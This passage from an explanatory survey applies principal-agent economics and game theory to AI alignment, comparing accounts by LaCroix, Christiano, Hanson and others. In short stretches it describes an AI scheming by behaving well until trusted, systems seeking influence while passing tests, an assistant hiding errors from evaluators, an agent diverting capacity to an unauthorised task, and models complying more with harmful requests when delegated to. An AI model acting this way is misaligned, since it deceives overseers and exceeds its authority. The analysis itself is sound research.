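| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the autobahn too and 6 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both cars therefore take the autobahn. This is the only *Nash equilibrium* of the game, meaning the only outcome in which neither car could do better by changing its route alone.

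Sourbut and colleagues measure *welfare* by the average payoff, which is 3 in equilibrium. The highest average the cars can reach is 4, when they take different routes. The *ideal* welfare is 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

Now suppose each passenger has exactly the same preferences as her car. Control is then perfect, but the passengers still sit in traffic and get 3 each. If the cars could agree to take turns on the beachfront, each passenger would get 4 on average.

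The loss from poor cooperation can be far greater. Suppose two travellers' assistants want rooms at the same hotel, and each can send the hotel's booking system one request or flood it with thousands. If both send one request, each traveller gets 0.99. If only one assistant floods the system, its traveller gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both do, the system nearly collapses and each traveller gets 0.01. Each assistant serves its own traveller better by flooding, whatever the other does, so both flood and the travellers lose almost everything. Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma like this one to prove that even when every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full gap between the worst welfare and the ideal.

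Nearly identical preferences don't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name an amount between 2 and 100 dollars, and both receive the lower amount. If the amounts differ, whoever named the lower one gets a two-dollar bonus and the other a two-dollar penalty. If both name 100, each gets 100, but either could get 101 by naming 99 instead. The same reasoning applies at every amount above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues show that in a version of this game, as the number of options grows, the players' preferences become almost the same while the loss approaches its maximum.

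The structural definition does not account well for these losses. Each car has its passenger's objective, and nobody in the model lacks any information, so neither of LaCroix's conditions holds between a passenger and her car. Each car's objective would differ from its principals' if the "principal(s)" were the two passengers together, with their joint wants as the objective, but then each car would count as misaligned because it serves its own passenger faithfully. It seems better to accept that interactions between agents can make them fail their principals in a way that neither condition describes.

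### Measuring alignment between an agent and its principal

To compare two sets of preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first remove differences that are only a matter of scale. They subtract a constant *c* from each utility function and divide the result by its size *m*:

*u*_ν = (*u* − *c*) ÷ *m*(*u* − *c*).

In their experiments, *c* is the average utility over all outcomes and *m* is the square root of the sum of the squares. The *individual alignment* of an agent with its principal is then

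IA = 1 − ½ *m*(*û*_ν − *u*_ν).

It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite.

For the outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB, with car 1's route written first, car 1 gets 3, 6, 2 and 0. Subtracting the average, 2.75, from each value and dividing by the length of the resulting vector, 4.33, gives 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. Suppose car 1's passenger prefers the beachfront and values the four outcomes at 0, 2, 6 and 4. The same steps give −0.67, −0.22, 0.67 and 0.22. The distance between the two resulting vectors is about 1.71. The individual alignment is 1 minus half this distance, or about 0.14.

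If the second passenger still agrees with her car, both cars take the autobahn, and the passengers get 0 and 3, or 1.5 on average. But if car 1 shared its passenger's preferences, it would always take the beachfront, leaving the autobahn to car 2, and each passenger would get 6. Correcting one car's objective would also end the congestion, without cooperation between the cars. Sourbut and colleagues say that solving all four problems is in general necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, but this case shows that it is not always necessary.

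Nor is it quite sufficient, because the formula ignores how strongly each principal cares. Suppose both passengers share their cars' preferences, but the first passenger's utilities are ten times as large, perhaps because she is on her way to hospital. Her alignment with her car is still 1. For the cars, it makes no difference which of them takes the beachfront, since their welfare is 4 either way. For the passengers it matters a great deal:

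| Outcome | First passenger | Second passenger | Passengers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 has the autobahn to itself | 60 | 2 | 31 |
| Both cars take the autobahn | 30 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Car 2 has the autobahn to itself | 20 | 6 | 13 |

Cars that cooperate perfectly could choose the last row, which gives the passengers less in total than they would get if the cars didn't cooperate at all. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that perfectly aligned and capable agents will reach an outcome in which no principal can gain without another losing. Guaranteeing the highest total welfare also requires every agent's utilities to be in the same proportion to its principal's. That means comparing how much different people care, which again raises the question of how to weigh one principal against another.

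### A limit on the loss

The main theorem sets an upper limit on the welfare the principals lose compared with the best they could reach:

*ŵ*\* − *ŵ* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*(1 − IA) + *r*\*[(*w*₀ − *w*_ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*.

The sum covers all *n* principals, and *m̂* is the size of each principal's utilities, so misalignment counts for more when the principal cares more. The difference *w*₀ − *w*_ε is the most welfare the agents can lose through their own mistakes, compared with the worst equilibrium they could reach without mistakes. CC is the agents' *collective capability*, the share they close of the gap between that equilibrium's welfare and the best reachable welfare. The constant *r*\* converts the agents' utilities into the principals', and *K* depends on how one measures distance. *R* is a remainder that can be zero if all the agents have the same preferences, or if their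 utilities are all in the same proportion to their principals'.

When the passengers share their cars' preferences and the cars make no mistakes, the limit simplifies to (1 − CC)(4 − 3), or 1 − CC. Cars that don't cooperate at all lose 1, the difference between 4 and 3. If they close half the gap, the passengers lose at most 0.5.

For the passenger who prefers the beachfront, the limit is much less useful. With *K* = 1, the first term alone is (4 ÷ 2) × 4.47 × 0.86, or about 7.7, but the two passengers' average loss cannot exceed 4.5 whatever routes are chosen. The theorem is therefore informative when control is already good, but when control is poor the limit may be too high to be informative.

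Sourbut and colleagues tested the relationships on randomly generated games. In one experiment they varied one of the four measures from 0 to 1 while keeping the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The general pattern also held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the limits were looser. Random games probably don't resemble the situations people build AI systems for, so the results are better evidence for the measures than for any ranking of real risks.

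A second experiment used 100 random games of various sizes to test whether an observer could estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer can compare the preferences of an agent and its principal over whatever outcomes appear in the sample. Judging capability requires knowing what the agent could have achieved, which a consistently poor agent may never show. The observer also has to see the agents act both alone and together, because agents that do well alone may cooperate badly.

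This model's second source of failure is capability, whereas LaCroix's is information. The two overlap when an agent lacks knowledge. In the number-guessing game, a guesser who doesn't know the number wins a tenth of the available prize on average, so their individual capability would be 0.1, even if they are extremely competent. The measure doesn't distinguish ignorance from incompetence, so it can't show whether the principal should inform the agent or replace it.

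Capability also covers cases that the structural definition leaves out, such as the assistant that adds two fares wrongly. But delegation games do not model a principal's ignorance. The principals never act, so in this model the traveller who cannot see the other fares is no worse off than one who can.

### Supervisors and sub-agents

An AI agent can also be a principal. A traveller might ask an assistant to plan a holiday, and the assistant might give the flights to one language model and the hotels to another. The assistant is then both the traveller's agent and the principal of the two sub-agents.

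An instruction can get lost at each handover. Suppose the traveller says she cannot accept a long wait, and each handover preserves this detail 95% of the time. The chance that it reaches the last agent is 77% after five handovers and about 60% after ten. If the detail is lost, the last agent can still book a trip with a long wait, even when every agent is aligned with its immediate principal and tries to do exactly what the previous one asked.

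Rauba and colleagues study a supervisor that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their answers, for example by a vote. They identify three sources of private information:

- **Context windows.** A sub-agent reads material that the supervisor has not read. If ten sub-agents each read 100,000 words and the supervisor can take in 200,000, it has to do without at least four-fifths of what they read.
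- **Opaque policies.** Billions of parameters determine what a sub-agent does. The supervisor cannot tell from these numbers how the sub-agent will behave.
- **Undisclosed reasoning.** The supervisor often sees only an answer and an explanation. The sub-agent may have written the explanation afterwards, and it may not match the reasoning that led to the answer.

A human supervisor mainly lacks time. If checking the work takes longer than doing it, she has no reason to delegate. A language model acting as supervisor can read for longer, but Rauba and colleagues note that models tend to lose information in long texts. Neither supervisor can yet reliably read the computations inside a model, and this limitation will matter more if future models do more of their reasoning in numbers instead of words.

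The opacity of policies differs from the other two because the sub-agent can't read its own parameters either, so Nyrup's doubt about self-knowledge also applies here. If the supervisor and the sub-agent are copies of the same model, opacity gives neither an advantage. They still differ in what they have read and in the reasoning they have done. Designers can reduce these differences by giving the supervisor more of the sub-agents' material, but the supervisor then has to do more of the work itself.

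Rauba and colleagues expect some to object that better technology will let supervisors observe everything. They reply that observation would still take resources, since otherwise there would be little reason to delegate. This is persuasive when the delegated task is reading, because the supervisor saves effort by not seeing everything. But it doesn't show that the missing information must matter, because a good summary can leave out most of a text and keep what the supervisor needs.

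The same paper uses the economists' categories to describe *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its principal doesn't share. Misbehaving now and concealing it is hidden action, while behaving well until people trust the system with more power is hidden knowledge, because the system conceals what kind of agent it is. In economics, the signing of a contract separates hidden knowledge from hidden action. Since a language model doesn't sign a contract, Rauba and colleagues suggest that its public release could be the dividing point instead.

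They propose to deal with these problems as economists would, by limiting what agents can do or rewarding them for serving the principal. Limits seem easier to apply. The inventor could offer her lawyer a bonus because she knew that he wanted money, but a supervisor may not know what a sub-agent's training has led it to pursue. A sub-agent without access to the traveller's credit card can't overspend, whatever its goals.

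### Delegation between agents with different principals

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most present-day AI agents probably have no hidden agenda, although they can still be misaligned in other ways. It expects this to change as agents begin to act for different users and organisations, or for other agents with undisclosed objectives. For instance, a traveller's assistant might delegate a hotel search to another company's agent, which earns commission from one chain. That agent could be perfectly aligned with its own company. The traveller would then face the problem of the sponsored flight again, this time through a second agent, and neither she nor her assistant may know that the commission exists.

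Delegation may also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on such requests. When one model delegated the task to another, four of the six carried it out in full more often than when working alone, and two did so less often. However, the researchers had also put the delegating model under pressure to perform.

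A partial safeguard is to limit the authority that passes down the chain. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that a sub-agent must not receive more authority than the agent that delegates to it. If the traveller allows her assistant to spend 500 dollars, the assistant can't authorise a sub-agent to spend 600. The limit must also apply to all the sub-agents together. Otherwise, the assistant could give five of them 500 dollars each, and they could spend 2,500 dollars without any of them exceeding its authority.

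## Arguments over which condition is primary

The traveller's assistant can fail her because it has the wrong objective or because it lacks a fact, and either fault can produce the other. Many writers nonetheless hold that one of the two is the real problem. LaCroix, in his 2022 draft, calls unequal information "the real cause" of value alignment problems, while others treat the system's objective as primary. Part of the disagreement comes from using words such as "real", "fundamental" and "primary" in at least four ways.

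### Four meanings of "primary"

A condition might be primary because no failure occurs without it, because it can produce failures by itself, because it causes most of the failures that actually happen, or because fixing it does the most good for the money. A condition can meet one of these criteria and not another. Suppose a travel company reviews 90 bad bookings. In 60 of them the assistant lacked a fact about the customer, and in 30 it had the fact but its objective gave that fact no weight. Neither condition is necessary, since each is absent from some of the failures, and either can cause a failure alone. Missing facts are the more common cause. But the company should start with the objective if adding a neglected factor, such as waiting time, takes an afternoon, while collecting the missing facts takes a questionnaire so long that customers leave.

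Reviews of real failures would be harder, because someone has to classify each one. The assistant that learned to hide installation errors because its evaluators could not see them could be classified as a case of mismatched objectives or of unequal information. Most published arguments therefore concern which conditions are necessary or sufficient for failure, though people often use them to decide where to intervene.

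### From unequal information to language

The argument in LaCroix's 2022 draft has seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Principal-agent problems are primarily problems of unequal information.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure as principal-agent problems.
3. So value alignment problems are primarily problems of unequal information.
4. Solving a problem of unequal information requires some means of transferring information, and a more complex problem requires a more powerful means.
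5. So solving a sufficiently complex alignment problem requires a very powerful means of transferring information.
6. Language is uniquely powerful in this respect.
7. So sufficiently complex value alignment requires language.

He supports the opening claim by considering the four combinations of same or different objectives and equal or unequal information. He argues that a problem is possible only when information is unequal, whether or not the objectives differ. "Primarily" thus means that unequal information is necessary for a problem and can be enough on its own.

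The claim about language rests on *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A traveller can ask for "the cheapest direct flight that doesn't leave before my daughter's school opens", and a listener who has never heard that sentence will understand it. People can therefore express an unlimited number of wants with a limited vocabulary and finitely many rules. LaCroix considers whether a machine that read thoughts directly could do without language. He replies that it would still be using one if thought itself takes place in a mental language, but philosophers dispute whether it does.

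A more serious weakness is the idea that solving a problem of unequal information requires transferring that information. The inventor could not see how hard her lawyer worked, and she never found out. She promised him a bonus, and he worked hard. She had to tell him the terms, but these were a single number, which would have been no longer if his work had been a hundred times as complicated. So complex hidden information doesn't always require complex communication.

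The idea works better when the principal knows something the agent doesn't, as in the number-guessing game, where someone has to tell the agent the number. This case is common in AI. But the economics of incentives barely covers this case, so it can't support the argument.

LaCroix also gives a second argument, and presents neither as definitive. The second starts from the failure of early AI, in which programmers had to write every rule by hand and the systems could not cope with anything unexpected. Machine learning replaced the rules with learned behaviour but kept hand-written objective functions, which are just as brittle. By analogy, he thinks, the objectives must become flexible too, and human values get their flexibility partly from language. This may well be right, but the problem it starts from is a fault in the objective, and language is the remedy.

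Large language models handle ordinary language well enough for most instructions about travel, yet most models in the sponsored-flight test still usually recommended the more expensive ticket. LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, so this result doesn't refute the claim, but it does mean that these systems lack something other than language.

### When the objective is the contract

LaCroix says that alignment problems and principal-agent problems are identical, "at least in terms of formal structure", but that their solutions may differ. This qualification is a problem for his argument because the economic result he relies on depends on a solution. Under full information, mismatched objectives do no harm because the principal can write an enforceable contract. If such contracts are not possible with AI, the result does not apply to it, however similar the two problems are in structure.

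The lawyer's contract gave him a reason to do work he still disliked. A traveller can't offer such a reason to an assistant whose objective covers only fares, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison implies that the objective is itself the contract. Assuming that she can rewrite the objective correctly means assuming that she has already solved the specification problem.

In their post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson discussed what economists' work on agency implies for dangerous AI. One commenter argued that people who delegate to an AI set its motives, so its motives are the contract and no court has to enforce it. Carlier and Davidson replied that a standard model would treat the motives as the agent's utility function and the contract as something separate. In the post itself, they suggest that modellers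 could replace wages with another resource that an AI cares about, such as computing power.

If they are right, full information could sometimes resolve a conflict with an AI as well. Suppose the assistant wants to minimise the traveller's total fares for the year. She promises that if it books the direct flight, which costs 40 dollars more, she will join a discount scheme that saves 60 dollars on later trips. The assistant then has a reason to book the direct flight, although its objective still ignores waiting. But this works only if its objective depends on something she can give or withhold, and if it believes her. She has nothing to offer an assistant that considers only the fare on the current booking.

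LaCroix reports in the draft that Gillian Hadfield made a related point to him, that a contract must also contain adequate incentives or penalties. He answers that an agent must understand an incentive before it can respond to it, so information still comes first. This shows that the remedy requires information, but not that a lack of information caused the problem.

LaCroix's 2026 paper revises the draft by allowing mismatched objectives to generate the problem in AI. LaCroix also writes that the economic problems emerge from the "interplay" of incentives and information, which is closer to Laffont and Martimort than the draft was. The revision is an improvement, but it undermines the 2022 argument. If a mismatch can do harm by itself in AI but not in economics, the two problems differ in exactly the respect in which that argument requires them to be alike. It no longer follows that alignment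 problems are primarily about information, and the argument for language loses its third step.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives an economic model of the kind of case the revision allows. An AI agent divides its capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises its apparent achievement. The owner knows what the agent values and correctly anticipates what it will do. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has ten units of capacity, values each unit of useful work at 1, and values *b* units of diversion at 3 ln(1 + *b*). It diverts two units, because any further capacity is worth more to it in useful work. The owner still loses those two units despite foreseeing the diversion.

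The model also includes a feedback effect, because diversion can cause an economy-wide loss that destroys part of everyone's income, and useful work is worth less as that loss becomes more likely. If the value of useful work fell to 0.75 in the example, the agent would divert three units. An extension lets owners improve their control by paying for verification, so more information about the agent's actions does help. But the original loss does not result from ignorance of the agent's aims.

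### Intent alignment, and knowing without pursuing

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which is known as *intent alignment*. An assistant that sends the traveller to the wrong airport because nobody mentioned her meeting is aligned in this sense but was badly informed. This definition makes a mismatch of aims necessary and sufficient for misalignment, as would Nyrup's proposal to reserve the name for the objectives axis.

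There is an argument for defining alignment by the assistant's aims, though the definition alone can't show that bad aims matter more than ignorance. An assistant that is trying to help has a reason to ask where the meeting is, mention what it is unsure about and accept correction, so its ignorance should shrink with time, whereas one that wants a commission has no reason to get rid of its bias. On this view, objectives are the best place to intervene even if missing facts cause most of today's failures.

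Rauba and colleagues go further, claiming that unequal information is harmless when incentives agree. Shared-payoff models, such as the partially observable off-switch game, contradict this claim by showing that good aims are not sufficient for a good result.

These models weaken the argument about where to intervene less, because they fix in advance what the players can say to each other. Both players would usually gain from being able to say more, so a human and an assistant with the same aim would want to improve their communication if they could. But the improvement may come too late. The warehouse operator learned that her robot's silence could mean danger only after the stack had fallen, and wanting to learn from a first mistake is of little use if the mistake is bad enough.

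Those who consider unequal information the primary condition might argue that a machine that knew what we wanted would do it. This is true by construction in an assistance game, but it is not guaranteed in a trained system, where the ability to predict what people want and the tendency to act on that prediction can develop separately.

LaCroix writes that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task the proxy stands for. That seems right for an image classifier, which has only the numbers. But a language model can explain that travellers hate nine-hour waits and still recommend a flight with one. Telling it again that they hate waiting would add nothing to what it can already explain.

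*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes a case of this kind, in which a user gives the agent access to private information, such as her messages, and the agent can infer from it how rich she is. The paper calls this *adversarial delegation* if the agent's recommendations cost more on average for rich users than for poor ones, although nobody asked it to match prices to what users can afford. The case is clearest when the user has explicitly told it not to. Here the principal's problem is that she has shared too much, which reverses the usual account of unequal information.

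The definition doesn't assume that the agent has intentions or even a utility function. It only compares the agent's inputs with its outputs, which makes the test easy to apply but doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. A model might steer rich users towards expensive hotels because training rewarded sales and so gave it a different aim. It might also do so because rich people in its training data stayed in expensive hotels and it can't fully ignore the association, which would be more like a bad habit. In both cases the agent has received the instruction and doesn't follow it, so a lack of information about what the user wants is a poor explanation.

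Better information for the *user* could still help. If she saw that the agent showed her more expensive hotels than it showed her neighbour, she could switch to another agent. Switching would protect her only if a better agent were available, and it would not change what the first agent does.

### Whether agency theory applies to far more capable agents

Greater capability might change which condition matters more. A very capable agent has more information that its principal lacks, and it can also do more in pursuit of a wrong objective. A debate that peaked in 2020 was about whether the economics of agency applies to such agents at all.

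The argument began with Christiano's two-part scenario. In the first part, machine learning makes it easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. As systems get better at the first kind of task, society increasingly optimises proxies. Law enforcement, for instance, reduces complaints and spreads a false sense of security. In the second part, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well whenever people test them, until so many fail together that people cannot recover control.

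The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a claim about agency failure, which economists have studied extensively. He finds it plausible that losses from agency failure grow roughly in proportion to what agents do. If AI doubled the value of delegated work from 100 to 200 and agents captured a tenth of it, people would lose 20 instead of 10 but keep 180 instead of 90. He writes that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic". Its models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and still find limited losses. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do worse with cleverer ones.

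Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually large *agency rents*, the gains an agent makes because its principal can't fully monitor it. He said ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems accumulated them, and that the worst of the harm would come later, outside any delegated task. Carlier and Davidson note that a worker who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer has done him great harm, but economists would not count that harm as an agency rent.

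Small losses can accumulate into large ones. If AI systems gained 2% of what people still owned each year and never gave any back, they would hold a third of people's original wealth after 20 years and nearly two-thirds after 50, though no single year's loss would look alarming. It is unclear whether AI systems could keep wealth in this way. Hanson and Christiano agree that the owners of AI might keep most of what it earns, and that only the rents would make the AI itself rich.

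The post also covers an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a powerful system does something catastrophic that its designers did not foresee. In an example from Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all economic models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so according to Carlier and Davidson, they "assume, rather than show" that this danger does not exist.

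They found other reasons for caution. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The results of agency models are also fragile, since small changes in the assumptions can change the best contract completely. The authors met an instance of this themselves. They had written that imperfect monitoring and diverging interests *will* give agents rents, and changed it to *could* after a commenter cited a model in which they do not. (The lawyer's rent, similarly, disappeared once he could afford to pay a fine.)

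In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong argues that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's case assumes that institutions or rivals can restrain AI. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is fair while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other AI systems do the enforcing, but not if AI outgrows human institutions very quickly. They add that people would stop using AI agents if they couldn't hold them to their contracts. A commenter doubts that people would notice this so quickly.

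Hanson was not persuaded. He replied under the post that he had not said the literature gives *strong evidence* against Christiano, only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied should supply the argument. He is right that gaps in the literature are not evidence of a catastrophe. But his appeal to models with perfectly rational agents is weaker than it sounds. The principals in those models are usually just as rational, so we can learn little from them about a principal who is less rational than the agent, like the child on the throne.

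*Governing AI Agents* expresses more confidence in agency theory and agency law, describing them as robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise. The two positions are compatible because that article deals largely with agents that carry out online tasks for people and companies, where courts can still hold the responsible party to account.

The ocean example suggests how capability affects the two conditions. No one could have forbidden the catalyst, because no one knew it was possible. If the machine had also given weight to people's need to breathe, their ignorance would have done them no harm. The more actions an agent can think of that its principal cannot, the less able she is to catch a bad one in advance, and the more she has to rely on the agent's objective. The widening gap in information therefore makes it more important to intervene on the objective.

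### Dividing a loss between causes

Another approach is to measure how much of a particular loss each condition caused. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines agency loss by comparing what the agent did with the best action that its *mandate* allowed, where the mandate is the record of what the principal has authorised:

*L* = *V*(best permitted action) − *V*(action the agent chose).

*V* is the value of an action given the mandate. The evaluator calculates both terms from the best available evidence, which may be better than the agent's, so the measure includes mistakes the agent could not have noticed. The paper leaves actions outside the agent's authority out of the formula and treats them separately as violations, so that a good result cannot offset a breach of authority.

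The paper lists five sources of loss: mandate, authority, information, coordination and adaptation. In the traveller's case, the assistant might misunderstand the task, think its spending limit is 430 dollars when it is 500, not know about her meeting, book a hotel for a different night from the flight, or conclude from one cheap trip that she always prefers cheap trips. The paper describes these sources as "classified, not summed" because they can overlap. It is theoretical and doesn't apply the scheme to real cases.

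A small example shows why adding them up would not work. Suppose a long wait costs the traveller 150 dollars and the wrong airport costs her 100. Three flights are available: one for 420 dollars with a long wait and the wrong airport, one for 460 that is direct but goes to the wrong airport, and one for 500 that is direct and goes to the right one. Their true costs are 670, 560 and 500. Her loss depends on what the assistant pursues and what it knows:

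| | It doesn't know about the meeting | It knows about the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| It minimises the fare | 170 | 170 |
| It minimises the fare plus any inconvenience to her | 60 | 0 |

When both faults are present, correcting the objective first saves 110 dollars, and then supplying the fact saves another 60. Supplying the fact first saves nothing, because the assistant gives it no weight, and correcting the objective then saves all 170. The missing fact is responsible for 60 dollars or for none, depending on the order. A standard method in game theory averages the two orders, which assigns 140 dollars to the objective and 30 to information. This is a reasonable convention, but the facts of the case do not require it.

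The example makes the objective look primary only because of how it is set up. If the booking site didn't list waiting times, an assistant with the objective of reducing them would lack the information to do so, and correcting the objective first would save much less.

### Where to intervene

Some failures have little to do with a mismatched objective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from a classic account by the economists Jensen and Meckling, who divided agency costs into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on *bonding* (binding itself to behave well), and the *residual loss* that remains. The paper describes ways an AI agent can cause residual loss even when nobody's interests diverge. For example, the agent may rely on a vendor's web page that the principal never sees and would have rejected as a source.

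Incentive pay, the usual remedy for a self-interested manager, is useless here. The paper recommends the other two remedies, human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do, which have to be traded off against each other. If the traveller lets her assistant book anything under 500 dollars without asking, she spends less time reviewing bookings, but more of them can go wrong.

When an agent may also be biased, it isn't obvious that learning more about the bias is worth the expense. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a human delegates a choice to an AI whose bias she knows only approximately. If she gives it full discretion, her expected loss is

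*b̄*² + *σ*²,

where *b̄* is the average bias and *σ*² is its variance. Suppose an assistant overspends on hotels by 10 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The loss is 100 + 100 = 200, and halving either number reduces it to 125. At first sight this splits the loss evenly between a bad objective and poor information. But an assistant that certainly had no bias would make both terms zero, so the formula divides up the effects of mismatch and leaves no share for ignorance alone.

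The human can do better by capping what the AI may choose. A looser cap lets the AI use more of what it knows but limits its bias less. The paper proves that she gains nothing by offering it a menu of caps in the hope that its choice will reveal how biased it is. It also finds that more interpretability, in the sense of a smaller variance, raises her loss when the best cap is less than twice the average bias.

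Suppose the right hotel price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars above the basic rate. If the assistant is known to want to overspend by 40 dollars, the traveller's best cap is 60 dollars above the basic rate, and her typical error is about 27.3 dollars. If it is equally likely to want to overspend by 30 or 50, the best cap is about 59 and her typical error falls slightly, to 26.9. The cap already restrains a strongly biased assistant, so she gains more from the chance of a milder bias than she loses from the chance of a worse one. When the bias is small, uncertainty about it increases her typical error, from 9.3 dollars if the assistant is known to want to overspend by 10 to 12.4 if it is equally likely to want to overspend by 0 or 20.

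This compares two different assistants, however, not one assistant before and after an inspection. If the traveller could find out whether her assistant's bias was 30 or 50, she would set the cap accordingly, and her typical error would fall further, to 26.2. Information about a given agent therefore still helps her in this example, though choosing an agent because its bias is predictable may not help.

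### When an imperfect agent is good enough

Principals need to know whether to delegate at all, but they rarely need to know which fault is worse. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a paper from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) weigh three things: the agent's *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), its *alignment* (how close its values are to the principal's), and its *reach* (which options and problems are open to it).

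Herrmann and colleagues begin with a principal who would let the agent make any decision. If the two share the same values, then by an earlier theorem she should do this only if she *totally trusts* the agent's beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she comes to expect at least *t* as well. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the requirement is more demanding, because the agent must share any preference she has between two actions once she knows its beliefs and values. Either bad information or bad values can therefore rule out unlimited delegation, which resembles the "or" in LaCroix's definition.

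For limited tasks the requirement is much weaker. Suppose a principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her timid agent assigns rain a 60% chance when it is certain and a 40% chance when it is impossible. She can safely let the agent decide on any single bet about rain, at any price, because it never does worse than she would on her own and sometimes does better. They will still disagree about some bets. If the agent's estimate is 60% and a ticket that pays 1 dollar for rain costs 90 cents, the agent will not buy it, but she would, because she can infer from the estimate that rain is certain.

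Greater knowledge can also make up for different values. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can choose to open a box that contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, each equally likely. The average is −12.50 dollars, so she would leave it closed if she decided alone. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box before he decides, but he values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size. The paper concludes that Alice should pay him 50 dollars to decide for her.

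The arithmetic doesn't support a fee that high. An expert with Alice's own values would open the box only after ruling out the loss of 400, and that help would be worth about 29 dollars to her on average. Bob also opens it after ruling out the 25 dollars, when the remaining outcomes average −25, so his help is worth at most about 23. Taking the square root shrinks the large loss and makes him too willing to take the risk, although the paper says his caution protects her. The general point still holds at a lower fee. For 10 dollars she should hire him, even though his values cost her about 6.

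Reach matters because a capable agent may face different problems from its principal. Suppose Alice can reach three boxes and opens those whose average payoff is not negative. She gets 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs, values and rule, but he can also reach two better boxes, and he gets 1.90 on average. Greater reach can also be harmful if the extra options include very bad ones.

To compare such cases, Herrmann and colleagues give each decision-maker a score, the expected loss from errors minus the expected gain from correct choices, and recommend delegating if the agent's score is lower. The score is flawed because it counts a missed gain twice, once as an error and once as a reduction in the expected gain. Suppose a bet wins 10 or loses 9 with equal probability. A principal who always takes it earns 0.5 on average and has a score of −0.5. An agent that avoids every loss but takes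 only half of the winning bets earns 2.5 on average and has a score of 0, so under the rule the principal should not delegate. Comparing the average payoffs directly would avoid this problem.

The framework provides little basis for calling either condition primary in general. When the task is fixed, greater accuracy can compensate for a fault in alignment, so the combined effect matters. As the principal delegates more kinds of decisions, more situations arise in which a single fault determines the outcome and nothing offsets it.

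### The rival definitions

Some accounts reject the question because they require both conditions. Rauba and colleagues take this position, as do Phelps and Ranson in *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), which is quoted in a comment under Hanson's post. Phelps and Ranson hold that a principal-agent conflict arises from unequal information together with a mismatch between the agent's utility and the principal's, and that training cannot remove this mismatch.

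In the table below, "enough alone" means that a condition can produce a failure without the other, and not that it always will.

| Account | Objective mismatch | Unequal information |
|---|---|---|
| LaCroix, 2022 draft | Neither necessary nor enough alone | Necessary, and enough alone |
| LaCroix, 2026 paper | Enough alone, not necessary | Enough alone, not necessary |
| Laffont and Martimort | Necessary, not enough alone | Necessary, not enough alone |
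| Rauba and colleagues; Phelps and Ranson | Necessary, not enough alone | Necessary, not enough alone |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, on assistance games | Absent by construction | Necessary, and enough alone |
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, on incomplete contracts | Enough alone | One of several reasons why a mismatch arises |
| Christiano, on intent alignment | Necessary and sufficient by definition | Neither necessary nor enough alone |
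| Sourbut and colleagues | Enough alone, not necessary | Not a separate condition: an agent's ignorance counts as a lack of capability |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Enough alone to rule out unlimited delegation, but good information can offset it in a particular task | Enough alone to rule out unlimited delegation, if the agent's beliefs are not trustworthy |

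## What experiments and incidents with AI agents show

The formal models specify what each party wants and knows. Researchers who test a real AI agent can control what it reads and who checks its work, but they have to infer its goal from its behavior. To separate the effects of mismatched objectives from those of unequal information, they would have to change the agent's goal and each party's information one at a time.

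Suppose a travel company tries this on 400 bookings, with 100 in each of four groups. In two groups the assistant earns a commission on certain flights, and in two groups the traveller sees only one fare. The number of bad bookings per 100 might follow either of these patterns:

| | If harm requires both conditions | If either condition is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No commission, all fares visible | 2 | 2 |
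| No commission, one fare visible | 2 | 20 |
| Commission, all fares visible | 2 | 30 |
| Commission, one fare visible | 40 | 45 |

The result could also depend on whether the company withholds fares from the traveller or the location of her meeting from the assistant.

### Changing the goal

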